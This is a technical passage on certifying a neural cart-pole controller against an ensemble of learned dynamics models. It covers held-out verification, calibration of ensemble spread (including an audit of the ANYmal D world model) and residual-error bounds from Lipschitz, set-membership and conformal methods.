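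*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a version that doesn't require convexity. It defines the complexity of a design as the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would have produced the same design on its own. For five scenarios and 95% confidence, the resulting upper bound on the failure probability is 76% if one scenario determined the design, 89% if two did, and 100% if all five did.

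Their theorem also requires that adding a scenario on which the design already works leaves the design unchanged. Gradient training doesn't meet this requirement, because adding a sixth member would change the controller's weights even if the controller already passed on it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a typical neural controller, and anyone who still counted the members that influenced its weights would count all five.

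In the extreme case, the engineer keeps training until every member passes. Wu and colleagues' method, which builds the verifier's bounds into training, comes close to this. The passes are still proofs about the members, but they are not statistical evidence about any other network, because the engineer would have kept training until every member passed.

The engineer can fix this by training the controller on one group of members and verifying it on a held-out group that was not used for training or for choosing between controllers. For the cart-pole, five training members and five held-out members would restore the 45% bound. Each verification run probably takes only seconds, so with 59 held-out members instead, most of the added computing time would go to training the networks.

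A held-out group can be used for only one test. If the controller fails and the engineer retrains it, the group has influenced training, so the next controller must be tested on new members. An engineer who plans to test several finished controllers on the same group can instead divide the 5% error allowance among them. With ten controllers, 59 passes bound the failure probability at 8.6% instead of 5%, and five passes bound it at 65% instead of 45%.

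It also helps to train the held-out members on separate recorded runs. Otherwise they share the quirks of the training members' dataset, which the controller may have learned to exploit. Separate runs can expose this, though they leave less data for the training members. They won't reveal errors that would appear in any recording of the same kind, such as the motor's 0.9u.

### Voting in ME-TRPO

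Letting ensemble members vote on a neural controller goes back to Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. They designed their method, ME-TRPO, to limit model exploitation. In one test on a simulated swimming robot, a controller trained on a single model kept improving on that model while its performance on the robot fell.

ME-TRPO alternates between collecting data from the real system, training an ordinary deep ensemble on all the data so far, and improving the controller in simulated runs on those networks. After every five updates to the controller, the method uses each network to estimate whether the controller's expected reward has improved. Training continues while the estimate has improved on more than 70% of the networks, or at least four in an ensemble of five. If the share stays below the threshold for several more updates,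 the method returns to the real system for more data.

Kurutach and colleagues compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks and found that performance improved with size, especially on the harder tasks. Of the ways they tried to simulate a run, picking a random network at every step was the most reliable. Keeping one network for the whole run allowed the controller to overfit to individual networks, and using the mean or median prediction didn't prevent overfitting either. Chua and colleagues found only minor differences between per-step and whole-run sampling, so the advantage of per-step sampling may depend on the training method.

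Per-step sampling is a random version of the switching reading, so it can help in training but is unlikely to find the worst sequence.

The vote was designed to decide when to stop improving a policy, not to check safety. It compares the new controller with the previous one, so a controller could win unanimously and still be unsafe on every member. It also uses average reward, which a rare crash may barely affect. In another experiment, Kurutach and colleagues replaced the vote with the controller's true performance. They found that this was too cautious and limited exploration, so the networks learned from poorer data. A controller that did badly on the real system still gave them useful data, but a safety check is supposed to prevent such runs.

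A 70% rule would be a weak safety test even with independent draws, since one failure among five members leaves the bound at 66%.

### Certified probabilities under a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian neural network's certificate seems stronger than a count of passes because it is a probability. Wicker and colleagues, for example, use a posterior over the network's weights to compute certified lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal safely. Their algorithm divides the state space into small cells and works backwards from the goal. For each cell, it samples boxes of weights from the posterior and keeps those in which every weight setting provably leads to a good enough next cell. The lower bound is the posterior probability of the boxes it keeps, with an allowance for noise.

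The certified probability depends on how the engineer approximated the posterior. On one obstacle course, Wicker and colleagues obtained an average certified probability of 0.399 with variational inference, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior, and 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from it. They attribute the higher figure to variational inference's tendency to understate uncertainty, but each approximation also had its own learned controller, which may explain part of the gap. When they optimised the controllers for certification, the gap almost disappeared, with averages of 0.762 and 0.789.

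The bound also depends on how much computation the algorithm uses. For a three-layer network, drawing more samples raised the average bound from 0.621 to 0.867 and took 1.5 times as long. A low certified probability may therefore reflect a loose bound rather than an unsafe controller.

When k of M members pass, the result has the same form as a Bayesian certificate, with a certified probability of k/M under a distribution that weights each member equally and keeps the chosen member fixed for the whole run. Five passes out of five give a probability of 1, which looks better than the Bayesian 0.399 only because the distribution contains just those five networks. The Bayesian calculation covers a far wider range of networks and includes noise. It also redraws the weights at every step, so the two probabilities apply to different kinds of plant.

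Both results concern a distribution over models. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) write in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* that their bounds are "valid only for a specifically trained BNN", meaning one particular Bayesian neural network. A count of passes is likewise valid only for the members that the engineer trained or, with held-out members and the appropriate confidence bound, for the training recipe that produced them.

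## Testing whether the spread covers the real plant

The engineer has to run the real cart to find out whether its behavior falls within the range of the members' predictions. Ordinary recordings are enough, as long as no member trained on them.

### The coverage test

1. Run the real plant with the controller under test, from many different allowed initial states, and keep these runs out of all training.
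2. At every step of every run, give each member the recorded state and action, and collect the predictions of the next state.
3. Measure the distance from the recorded next state to the hull of these predictions and to the box around them, in the same normalised units as the margin.
4. Start each member at the first state of the run and let the controller steer it over the full horizon, with the member running on its own predictions. At each step, measure the same distances from the recorded state to the members' states.
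5. Report coverage, both at one step and over the full horizon, along with the largest distance in each run.

The distance to the hull is the smallest value of ‖x′ − Σₘ λₘfₘ(x, u)‖ over all averaging weights, where x′ is the recorded next state. Standard optimisation software finds it almost instantly for five members. The distance to the box is easier to compute because each coordinate can be checked separately. The two distances can differ a lot. If two members predict (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the plant goes to (1, 0), its next state is inside the box but 0.71 from the hull.

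The one-step distances matter for a proof about varying mixtures, which covers a recorded run if the next state is in the hull at every step. The full-horizon distances matter for a proof about fixed members. If every member stays in a convex safe set, and the real state lies in the hull of the members' states at the same step, then the real state is safe too, even if the plant is not one of the members. (The engineer already knows whether a recorded run was safe, of course. The test estimates how often the same argument would work for new runs.)

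The runs should come from the controller under test because it may take the plant to states that the training data don't include. If running it before the proof is too risky, the engineer can tether the pole, or use a similar controller and treat the result as weaker evidence.

Testing an ensemble on its training episodes rather than held-out ones can make it look better than it is. Singh scored the same rebuilt robot models on both. The ratio of error to spread was about the same for both at one step, but at 100 steps the ratio on the training episodes was 0.65 times the ratio on the held-out ones.

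### Counting runs instead of steps

The 1,000 steps in fifty 20-step runs aren't independent tests. If the motor is hot in one run, the members may miss at all 20 steps for that reason. If there were no misses, 1,000 independent tests would show with 95% confidence that the probability of a miss is at most 0.3%. Fifty independent runs without a miss show, with the same confidence, only that at most 5.8% of runs would contain one.

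Dependence between steps can also make a good ensemble look bad. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) simulates seven-member forecasts that are reliable by construction and counts how often the true value takes each rank among the members. The counts were still much more uneven at the longer forecast time. *Toward Principled Generative Data Assimilation of Turbulent Flows from Sparse Observations* (2026) computes coverage for each test trajectory and then takes the mean over trajectories, which is a sensible way to average.

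State variables aren't independent tests either. In one of Singh's models, the predicted standard deviation correlated positively with the error for all 45 state variables. Treating the variables as 45 independent coin tosses gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. But errors and predicted standard deviations both tend to grow during a run, so even pairing one run's predicted standard deviations with another run's errors gave positive correlations for about 44 variables on average. A test that shuffled whole trajectories gave a p-value of 0.56.

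### What a right-sized spread looks like

If the plant were a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five members, its next state would be equally likely, in each coordinate, to take any of the six possible ranks among their predictions. Weather forecasters plot these ranks as a histogram. A slope indicates bias, a U shape indicates that the members are too close together, and a dome indicates that they are too far apart. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) uses the term "outlier statistic" for the share of cases in the two end bins, where the true value is outside the ensemble's range. For five members, this share should be one third.

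Another check compares the squared error of the ensemble mean with the members' variance. Suppose the members and the plant are independent draws from one distribution with variance v. The mean of five members has variance v/5, so its squared distance from the plant averages v + v/5, or 1.2v. For n members, the factor is (n + 1)/n, which Dirkson and Buehner (2025) give in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* They note that it holds under a weaker condition than independence. The members' variance has to be calculated by dividing by n − 1. Sensor noise adds to the measured error, so its variance should be subtracted from the squared error before the comparison.

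An ensemble can pass both checks and still be wrong. The members might predict too far left when the cart moves quickly to the right, too far right when it moves quickly to the left, and spread too widely when it stands still. Pooling all three cases can give a flat histogram. Dirkson and Buehner also prove that an unbiased ensemble can wrongly pass the squared-error check, because an error in how much the members vary overall can offset an error in how closely they follow the truth. Repeating the checks separately for different parts of the state space, such as a nearly upright pole and a fast-swinging one, helps.

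Hull coverage can be low even when the spread is large enough, because a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five members' predictions would fall inside the cart-pole's hull at most one time in six. The distance from the hull is more informative. A cart that is outside the hull on most steps, but never by more than 0.001 units, is much less of a problem than one that is outside by 0.2 units on a few steps.

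### Ranking errors and sizing them

An ensemble's spread can show where the errors are largest without accurately estimating their size. For example, if the spread at three states is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and the errors there are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the spread ranks the states correctly, but every error is ten times the spread.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the spreads matches the order of the errors. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying every spread by ten doesn't change it, so the size of the spreads needs a separate measure, coverage.

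An engineer can use the ranking alone to decide where to record more data, and it could also serve as a run-time alarm. But a proof needs the spread to be the right size, because the verifier only checks plants within the members' range. In the example above, it would check next states up to a few hundredths of a unit from the mean, while the real plant's next state was up to 0.3 units away.

### The ANYmal D audit

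Singh's audit, published in November 2026, measured both properties for the Robotic World Model, the model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. It is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier states. Its follow-up, RWM-U, subtracts the disagreement among five output heads from the reward when training a controller. Singh divided the released recording, which contains ten 20-second episodes at 50 steps per second, into 20 non-overlapping trajectories.

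The ensemble's disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. Errors grow with time, so a step counter would also rank them, but the disagreement ranked them better than the counter at every horizon from 8 steps up. With both the run and the step held fixed, the ordinary correlation over 368 steps was 0.42, compared with 0.61 when pooled. This suggests that the disagreement is better at identifying bad runs than bad moments within a run. At 8 and 32 steps, the within-run correlation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so this result offers little support for using disagreement within a 20-step run.

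The size of the spread was badly wrong. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the five heads' predictions, and each column pools all steps up to the given horizon. The values for a correctly sized spread assume normally distributed errors.

| Horizon in steps | 1 | 8 | 32 | 100 | 368 | Right-sized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error divided by mean spread | 8.3 | 15.1 | 22.6 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 0.80 |
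| Errors within one spread | 16% | 10% | 7.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 68% |
| Errors within two spreads | 30% | 20% | 14% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 95% |
| Factor that restores 68% | 6.6 | 10–12 | 16–19 | 31 | 42 | 1 |

The ensemble members disagreed too little even at one step, before any error had accumulated. Singh compared the squared one-step error with the squared error that the spread implies, so a spread of the right size would give a ratio of 1. The table below also shows one-sigma coverage (the share of errors no larger than the spread) over 100 steps, with each member taking its own predictions as input.

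| Ensemble of five | Trajectories | Squared-error ratio at one step | One-sigma coverage over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 | 174 | 33% |
| Rebuilt, with a shared trunk | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Rebuilt, trained separately | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |

The 95% interval for the released model's ratio ran from 82 to 255, and all three intervals were above 1. The released and rebuilt shared-trunk models have the same architecture, so the trunk can't explain the difference between their ratios, 174 and 7.6. Differences in training probably explain it, but no released file records which data trained the released model.

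### How a shared trunk hides errors

An error in the shared trunk affects all five heads. Suppose each member's error in one coordinate is a common error of 0.3 plus an error of its own with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging the members reduces their own errors but not the common one, so the mean's squared error is 0.3² + 0.1²/5, or 0.092. The members' variance is 0.01, which implies a squared error of 0.012. The mean's squared error is 7.7 times that, about the same ratio as for the rebuilt shared-trunk ensembles.

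Separately trained networks can also share an error. In the same calculation, a shared error of 0.17 gives a ratio of 2.6, the same ratio as in the separately trained ensemble. Training the members separately therefore solves only part of the problem.

Singh compared shared-trunk ensembles with ensembles of separate networks over 100 steps, feeding the ensemble mean back to all members. The mean error was 10.5 times the mean spread for shared-trunk ensembles and 5.2 times for separate networks. One-sigma coverage was 8% with a shared trunk and 15% with separate networks. Most of the improvement in the ratio of error to spread came from a spread 1.65 times as large, and the rest from errors smaller by a factor of 1.23. The separate networks also had about 3.5 times as many parameters. With the number of parameters matched, they still improved the ratio by a factor of 1.8, but that comparison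 was too small to rule out chance.

Training the models separately is practical at this scale. Five full models took about 4.8 hours to train on two processor cores, and the cart-pole's networks would be much smaller.

### Feeding back the mean

The released evaluation code averages the five heads' predictions at each step and gives all of them the average as the next input, so their trajectories cannot separate over time. Their disagreement at step 100 therefore shows only how far they differ after one step from the same state, while the prediction error has accumulated over 100 steps.

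Suppose the members' predictions of a cart's movement in one step differ by constant amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. If each member runs on its own predictions, the standard deviation of their predicted positions grows to 2 cm after 20 steps. If every member instead starts each step from the mean prediction, the standard deviation stays at 0.1 cm.

Running each head on its own predictions raised the released model's one-sigma coverage over 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. This closed about three quarters of the gap between the spread and the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. It helped the rebuilt ensembles about as much.

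A verifier that checks fixed members runs each one on its own predictions, so the higher coverage figures apply to it. The method that verifies the mean plant with a disturbance also avoids the problem, because the disturbance accumulates from step to step. An engineer who tests coverage with existing simulation code should check which state that code feeds back.

### What rescaling repaired

The simplest correction is to multiply the spread by a constant, but a factor that fits one-step predictions is too small at longer horizons. Singh instead fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine of the ten episodes and tested the multipliers on the tenth. With them, the released model's one-sigma coverage was between 68% and 69% at all six horizons tested.

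Even after rescaling, large errors were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Only 84% of errors over 100 steps were within two spreads, when 95% should have been. A safety proof depends on the largest errors, so a repair that corrects only the typical error is of limited use for verification.

The released model may also have been trained on the test episodes. For rebuilt models that weren't trained on them, the multipliers brought coverage within ten percentage points of 68% in only 72 of 180 comparisons, although pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67%. Multipliers fitted to one model didn't work on another, where they changed coverage by up to 67.5 percentage points compared with that model's own multipliers. An engineer who retrains the ensemble therefore has to fit the multipliers again.

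Multiplying each member's deviation from the mean by such a factor would widen the set of plants that the verifier checks. But with a one-step factor of 6.6, many controllers that pass on the original members would probably fail. Using the held-out errors to bound the residual error is more direct.

### From sigma coverage to hull coverage

The audit's coverage figures measure the share of individual state variables whose errors are within some number of standard deviations. A proof for mixtures of the ensemble members needs the whole next state to be in the convex hull of their predictions, which is a much stricter condition.

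The two-sigma figures imply that the box covered at most 30% of real next states. The five members' predictions always lie within two spreads of their mean, but only 30% of the released model's one-step errors were within two spreads. On average over the 45 variables, the real value was therefore outside the members' range at least 70% of the time, whereas a sixth draw from the same distribution as the members' predictions would be outside it a third of the time. The box can't have covered a larger share of states than the average variable's range did, because it requires all 45 variables to be in range at once.

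Box coverage can be poor even when sigma coverage is good. If each of 45 independent variables were in range two thirds of the time, all of them would be in range together about once in 84 million steps. The robot's variables are strongly related, so this would happen more often, but the flat hull of five predictions would still almost never contain the next state exactly. The cart-pole has only four variables, so its engineer can measure hull distances directly instead of relying on standard deviations.

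### How far the audit generalises

The audit covers one robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), a longer report on the same model, shows that the recording is simulated, since every joint speed and command is exactly zero at each reset. The robot trots on flat ground throughout and never falls. A held-out episode therefore tests new walking speeds and turning rates but no new kind of movement.

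Several of the comparisons between rebuilt ensembles also use only four held-out trajectories from two episodes, too few for a two-sided test of the kind Singh used to give a p-value below 1/8. When the audit first used four trajectories, the released model's one-step disagreement misleadingly seemed unrelated to its error, with a positive correlation in only 23 of 45 variables. The correlation was positive in 44 when the audit used 20 trajectories.

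The rebuilt models trained on about 0.13% as much data as the original, and more data could change both their errors and their disagreement. So the figure of 174 is no basis for predicting a cart-pole ensemble's result. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because any ensemble with a shared trunk or a fed-back mean will lose some of its spread in the same way.

### Away from the training data

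Ranking can also fail when the controller leaves the region that the data cover. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (August 2026), Vakalis tested models that predict a compressed representation of camera images instead of the physical state. One test used five predictors that started from different random weights but shared a fixed image encoder. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained controller, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

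A follow-up test varied the starting situation and the future actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the training data. Adding a term that grows with distance from the data slightly improved the ranking for the original five predictors, but slightly worsened it when Vakalis applied the same formula to two other families of models. Disagreement alone had rank correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 for those families, so it remained useful, but to very different degrees. None of these results shows whether the disagreement had the right size.

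In some models of this kind, disagreement can even shrink as the error grows. *Biased Dreams* examines models that run for 50 steps in a compressed representation, with five predictors to measure disagreement. Some runs that started in unfamiliar situations drifted back towards familiar ones, where the predictors agreed, although the real system would have gone elsewhere. In a comparison ensemble that worked on physical states, the predictions became unstable, but disagreement rose along with the error, so the problem was visible. The cart-pole's members also work on physical states, which makes a rise in disagreement more likely, but the comparison was qualitative and used a different simulated robot.

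A coverage result only supports conclusions near the held-out runs, and the verifier's over-approximated reachable sets can extend well beyond them. The engineer should compare the two regions and record more runs where the reachable sets contain states far from any recorded state. Some of those states may be in the sets only because the verifier's bounds are loose, in which case tightening the bounds is the better solution.

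### Ensembles with a well-sized spread

Some ensembles do much better, particularly when their training loss rewards an appropriate spread. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, trained networks to predict four simulated systems, including fluids and chemical reactions. Each ensemble was a single network given eight different random inputs to produce eight predictions. The simulations were deterministic, so except in one system with a hidden variable, the spread had to represent ignorance rather than noise.

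The loss adds up the members' errors and then subtracts a term, absent from ordinary training, that grows with the distances between the members' predictions. With two members and one variable, the "fair" version of this loss equals the distance from the real value to the interval between the two predictions, so it is zero whenever the real value lies between them.

Greenbury and colleagues compared the nominal coverage of the ensembles' intervals with their actual coverage, at levels from 5% to 95%. For predictions from a true state, the average difference was 4 percentage points on two of the systems. On the other two it was 12 and 20 points, and the intervals were too narrow. Coverage usually got worse over 100-step runs.

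An engineer could use this method by fixing five of the random inputs and verifying the five resulting networks. The coverage test would still be necessary, because the networks would share all their weights, and so probably many errors, and because the loss matches the spread in each state variable separately, not the shape of the hull.

The spread of an ordinary deep ensemble isn't always too narrow. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) forecasts the size of lesions in medical scans, and its deep ensemble's 95% intervals contained 99.7% of the true values before any correction. For a safety proof, intervals that are too wide are less dangerous than intervals that are too narrow, because they lead the verifier to reject safe controllers rather than approve unsafe ones.

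Singh's separately trained ensemble also came fairly close over 100 steps. When each member ran on its own predictions, coverage was 60% against a target of 68%, though this was measured on four trajectories. Ensembles of three separate networks, tested on 20 trajectories, reached 48% coverage.

### Symptoms and causes

The pattern of misses is often a clue to what is wrong with an ensemble. Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the table lists the most likely cause of each and a way to check it.

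| Symptom in the held-out runs | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The real state is always on the same side of all members | A missing measurement, networks that are too small, or a quirk of the shared data | Add the measurement, enlarge the networks or record new data; new seeds won't help |
| The real state is often outside the range, on both sides | Members that are too alike, perhaps because they share a trunk | Train separate networks on different subsets of the runs |
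| Misses fill some runs completely and are absent from others | A condition that changes between runs, such as motor temperature or load | Record the condition and give it to the members as an input |
| One-step coverage is good, but coverage falls with the horizon | The code feeds back the mean, or a small common error accumulates | Run each member on its own predictions; if coverage still falls, train on longer rollouts |
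| The box contains the next state, but the hull doesn't | Too few members for the number of state variables, or coordinates that combine in a way no member predicts | Measure the hull distance, then add members or verify the box |
| The real state is almost always near the middle of the range | A poorly trained member, or random prior functions with too large a scale | Repeat the entry test or reduce the scale |
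| Coverage is good on the old controller's runs but poor on the new one's | The new controller visits states that the data don't cover | Record runs with the new controller and retrain |
| Disagreement falls during a run while the error grows | A model with a compressed state that drifts towards familiar situations | Compare predictions with measured physical quantities |
| The members' own noise estimates are close to zero | A loss that is smallest at zero variance | Train with the likelihood loss and test it on data with known noise |

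## Extending the guarantee to a plant outside the hull

Without a bound on the residual error, verifying the controller on every member guarantees nothing about a plant outside the hull. Suppose the real cart-pole behaves exactly like member 1, except that it jumps to the end of the rail from one state on its path. The controller fails on this plant, yet all five proofs remain correct. A larger margin wouldn't help, because nothing limits the size of the jump.

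If the engineer can bound the residual error by ε, they can calculate how far the plant may drift from the members and compare that distance with the margin.

### Drifting away from one member

Let F be the closed loop of one member and G the real closed loop, and suppose ‖G(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ ε at every state x the plant visits. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of F, so that F multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L.

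Start the member and the plant from the same state, and let eₖ be the distance between them after k steps. In the next step, F turns the existing gap into at most Leₖ, and the plant's departure from F adds at most ε, so eₖ₊₁ ≤ Leₖ + ε. Since e₀ = 0, this gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1),

or kε if L = 1. The member's state is at least 0.3 from every unsafe state, so the plant is safe as long as eₖ is below 0.3. The table applies this to the cart-pole with ε = 0.01.

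| L | Deviation after 20 steps | Steps guaranteed | For all 20 steps, ε must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 20 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.015 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 14 | 0.0052 |
| 1.2 | 1.87 | 10 | 0.0016 |

If L is below 1, the deviation never exceeds ε/(1 − L), no matter how long the run is. If L is above 1, the deviation grows exponentially, and a small increase in L matters more than a small increase in ε.

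The margin of 0.3 is the smallest over all steps, while the deviation is largest at the end. If the verifier outputs a margin for each step, an engineer can compare it with the deviation at that step. With L = 1.1, the guarantee would still cover all 20 steps if the reachable sets at steps 15 to 20 were far enough from the unsafe states (0.57 units at step 20). Noise of size at most w increases the bound on the deviation, because ε + w replaces ε.

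The bound can be far too pessimistic when the state variables interact. Member 1 of the two-matrix example sends (x, y) to (1.5y, 0), so its Lipschitz constant is 1.5, and the formula bounds the deviation after 20 steps at about 6,650ε. But each error disappears within two steps under this member, so the true deviation is at most 2.5ε. Counting y three times as much as x when measuring distance removes most of the excess. The Lipschitz constant then falls to 0.5, a residual error of ε counts as at most 3ε, and the deviation is at most 6ε.

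The engineer doesn't have to know which member is close to the plant, since all five pass, but L must then be the largest of the members' constants. The same member must be close to the plant at every state. The unchanging plant in the earlier example follows member 1 at (0, 1) and member 2 at (1.5, 0), so its distance from the nearest member is zero at both states, but it still reaches the unsafe value of 2.25.

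### Adding ε to the hull

If the plant is only known to stay within ε of the hull, the engineer needs the varying-mixture check with a ball of radius ε added at every step. The next reachable set must contain every point Σₘ λₘFₘ(x) + d, where x is in the current set and d has length at most ε. In the version that follows the mean plant, the engineer widens the disturbance box by ε on each side.

Existing software can handle disturbances like this in large models. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) presents a method that computes verified tubes for nonlinear and neural network dynamics with up to 168 state variables, at up to 67 updates per second. However, the method designs its own feedback controller, while the cart-pole's engineer has a finished neural controller to check.

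The convex-set method needs only a small change. The engineer requires every member to map a convex set S to points at least ε inside S, rather than just into S. The points at least ε inside S also form a convex set, so every mixture maps S into that smaller set. A plant within ε of a mixture therefore stays in S, and the controller is safe on the plant for all time.

For example, the closed loops 0.9x + 1 and 0.9x − 1 both map the interval [−10, 10] into itself, but 0.9x + 1 sends 10 to exactly 10, so any outward error would take the state outside the interval. With a residual error of up to ε = 0.1, the interval [−11, 11] works, because the loops send its ends no further out than 10.9 and the error adds at most 0.1. The guaranteed boundary moves outwards by a whole unit because the loops correct only a tenth of any displacement per step.

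In continuous time, ε bounds an error in velocity, and the barrier condition becomes ∇B(x)·Fₘ(x) ≤ −ε‖∇B(x)‖ for every member. The error can raise the rate of change of B by at most ε‖∇B(x)‖, so B still never increases. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) use a condition of this kind with a single learned model and point out that the error bound only has to hold along the plant's actual trajectory.

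### Where the bound has to hold

No learned model is accurate everywhere, but the error bound ε only needs to hold locally. Let D be a region of states in which the residual error is at most ε when the controller chooses the action. The engineer computes a tube of sets T₀, …, T₂₀. T₀ contains all the initial states, and each Tₜ₊₁ contains every state that a plant within ε of the hull could reach from Tₜ in one step. The engineer then checks that T₀, …, T₁₉ all lie in D.

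The real plant must stay in this tube. It starts in T₀. If its state at step t is in Tₜ, that state is also in D, so the residual error there is at most ε, and the next state is in Tₜ₊₁. By induction, the state is in Tₜ at every step t up to 20. The guarantee holds however the plant behaves outside D, because its state doesn't leave D.

Each step of the proof uses ε only at a state already known to be in the tube, so the proof isn't circular. Choosing ε can still be circular, because a larger ε widens the tube, and a wider tube contains states further from the data, where the error is usually larger.

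Suppose L = 1, the member's path follows a recorded run exactly, and the residual error is 0.005 on that run and grows by 0.01 per unit of distance from it. In a region that extends a distance ρ from the run, ε is 0.005 + 0.01ρ, and the tube's final radius is 20ε. The tube just fits inside the region when ρ = 0.125. If the error grows by 0.05 per unit instead, the final radius is 0.1 + ρ, which is always larger than ρ, so the tube never fits. Using a separate ε for each step solves this problem, because each ε has to bound the error only within the tube at that step. The final radius is then 0.17.

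### Where ε comes from

Because recorded transitions can't provide ε by themselves, every method for finding it adds an assumption.

| Method | Main assumption | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants and dense data | A limit on how fast the model's error changes | The error at every state in a region |
| Set membership | A bound on the noise, plus a Lipschitz constant if the plant is nonlinear | The next states of every plant that fits the data |
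| Conformal prediction | New runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs | The error in a stated share of runs |
| Gaussian process samples | A limit on the complexity of the unknown dynamics | The distance to the closest sample, with a stated probability |

### Lipschitz constants and dense data

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) calculates ε for a single model from how densely the data cover a region. If s is a Lipschitz constant of the model's error, the error at a new point is at most the error at the nearest training point plus s times the distance to it. Over the whole region, this gives ε = sb + r, where r is the largest training error and b is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest training point. In the paper's one-dimensional example, s = 0.19, b = 0.36 and r = 0.12, so ε is about 0.19.

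The formula extends to an ensemble. Let r be the largest distance from a recorded next state to the hull, and let s be the largest of the members' error constants. At a new point, we average the members' predictions using the weights that best fit the nearest recorded point. The error of this mixture is a weighted average of the members' errors, so it changes by at most s times the distance between the two points. It is at most r at the recorded point, so at the new point it is at most r plus s times that distance.

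Dense coverage takes a lot of data. The cart-pole's inputs have five dimensions, four for the state and one for the action. To bring b below 0.1 in a cube with sides of 1 normalised unit, a grid needs 12 points per side, or about 250,000 points. Halving b takes 32 times as many points.

The weak point is s, which Knuth and colleagues estimate from the steepest slopes between pairs of sampled points, using extreme value theory to extrapolate to the steepest slope possible. Their estimate should exceed the true constant with 97.5% probability, but the theory guarantees this only as the number of samples goes to infinity. The method also needs independent samples and a plant without noise. With noise, the same state and action could give two different results, which would imply an infinite slope.

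In a test on a simulated drone with six state variables, nine million training points gave ε = 0.134. The largest tracking error in 100 runs was about 0.01. A planner that used the same feedback method but ignored the error bound had an average maximum tracking error of 10.6.

The drone's error did not accumulate, because the feedback method steered the drone back to the planned path at every step. Steering back at every step requires at least as many controls as state variables. The drone model had six of each, but the cart-pole has one control and four state variables, so its engineer has to allow for accumulated error.

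*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) applies a similar idea without a learned model. It places a ball around each recorded next state, with a radius that depends on the distance from the recorded state and action. It uses the Lipschitz constants of the plant itself, which are usually larger than those of a good model's error.

### Keeping every plant that fits the data

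Set membership instead assumes a bound on the noise. The engineer keeps every plant that could have produced the recorded data with noise no larger than the bound, and computes a reachable set for all of them together. For an ensemble, ε would be the largest distance from the hull to any of these plants' next states. If the noise bound is too small, the method may discard the real plant.

The resulting sets can be very large. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a set-membership method the true noise bound for a linear system with five state variables. They compared its sets after five steps with sets calibrated to contain at least 95% of runs. When the noise had the same value in all five variables, the set-membership sets were 2.6 times as large on average. When each variable had independent noise, they were 47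 million times as large, or about 34 times per dimension. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 runs reduced their volume by only 16%.

Set membership covers every allowed noise sequence, so its sets should be somewhat larger. But most of the growth came from multiplying the uncertain model by the current set at every step, which means a larger set adds more uncertainty at the next step. This growth is common when a method treats a fixed unknown as if it could change.

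### Calibrating on whole runs

Conformal prediction needs no smoothness assumption, because it bounds the error for most runs instead of all of them. The engineer records n calibration runs of the real plant that no ensemble member was trained on, and gives each run one score, such as its largest distance from the hull at any step. If the calibration runs and a new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new run scores higher than all n calibration runs with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The highest score among 19 calibration runs therefore bounds the score of a new run with probability at least 95%, and 99 runs give 99%.

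Because each run has a single score, the bound covers all of the run's steps at once, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the horizon.

The 95% is the average coverage over all the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded, and some sets give less. With 100 runs and the usual rule, which takes the fifth-highest score, 43.6% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%. Huang and colleagues therefore use the second-highest score, which gives at least 95% coverage with at least 95% confidence. This stricter guarantee needs at least 59 runs, by the same calculation as for a count of passes.

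The engineer can also choose a score that includes the error accumulated since the start of the run. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, scores based on one-step errors produced sets with 11 times the volume of those based on accumulated error. With one-step errors, the engineer has to add an error set at every step, as if the worst errors all occurred in the same run.

For the cart-pole, the engineer could start every member at the first state of a recorded run and let the controller steer each one. The run's score would be the largest distance at any step between the real state and the nearest member's state. Every member stays at least 0.3 from the unsafe states, so any run with a score below 0.3 is safe. This calculation needs neither L nor ε, and the nearest member can change from step to step.

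However, this score adds little if the engineer only wants to know how the same controller will perform from initial states drawn from the same distribution. If 59 runs are all safe, the engineer can already conclude with 95% confidence, without using a model, that at least 95% of such runs are safe. The members help when the engineer wants to apply the calibrated error to conditions that were rare or absent in the calibration runs, such as unusual initial states. This works only if the models' error changes less between conditions than the plant's behaviour does.

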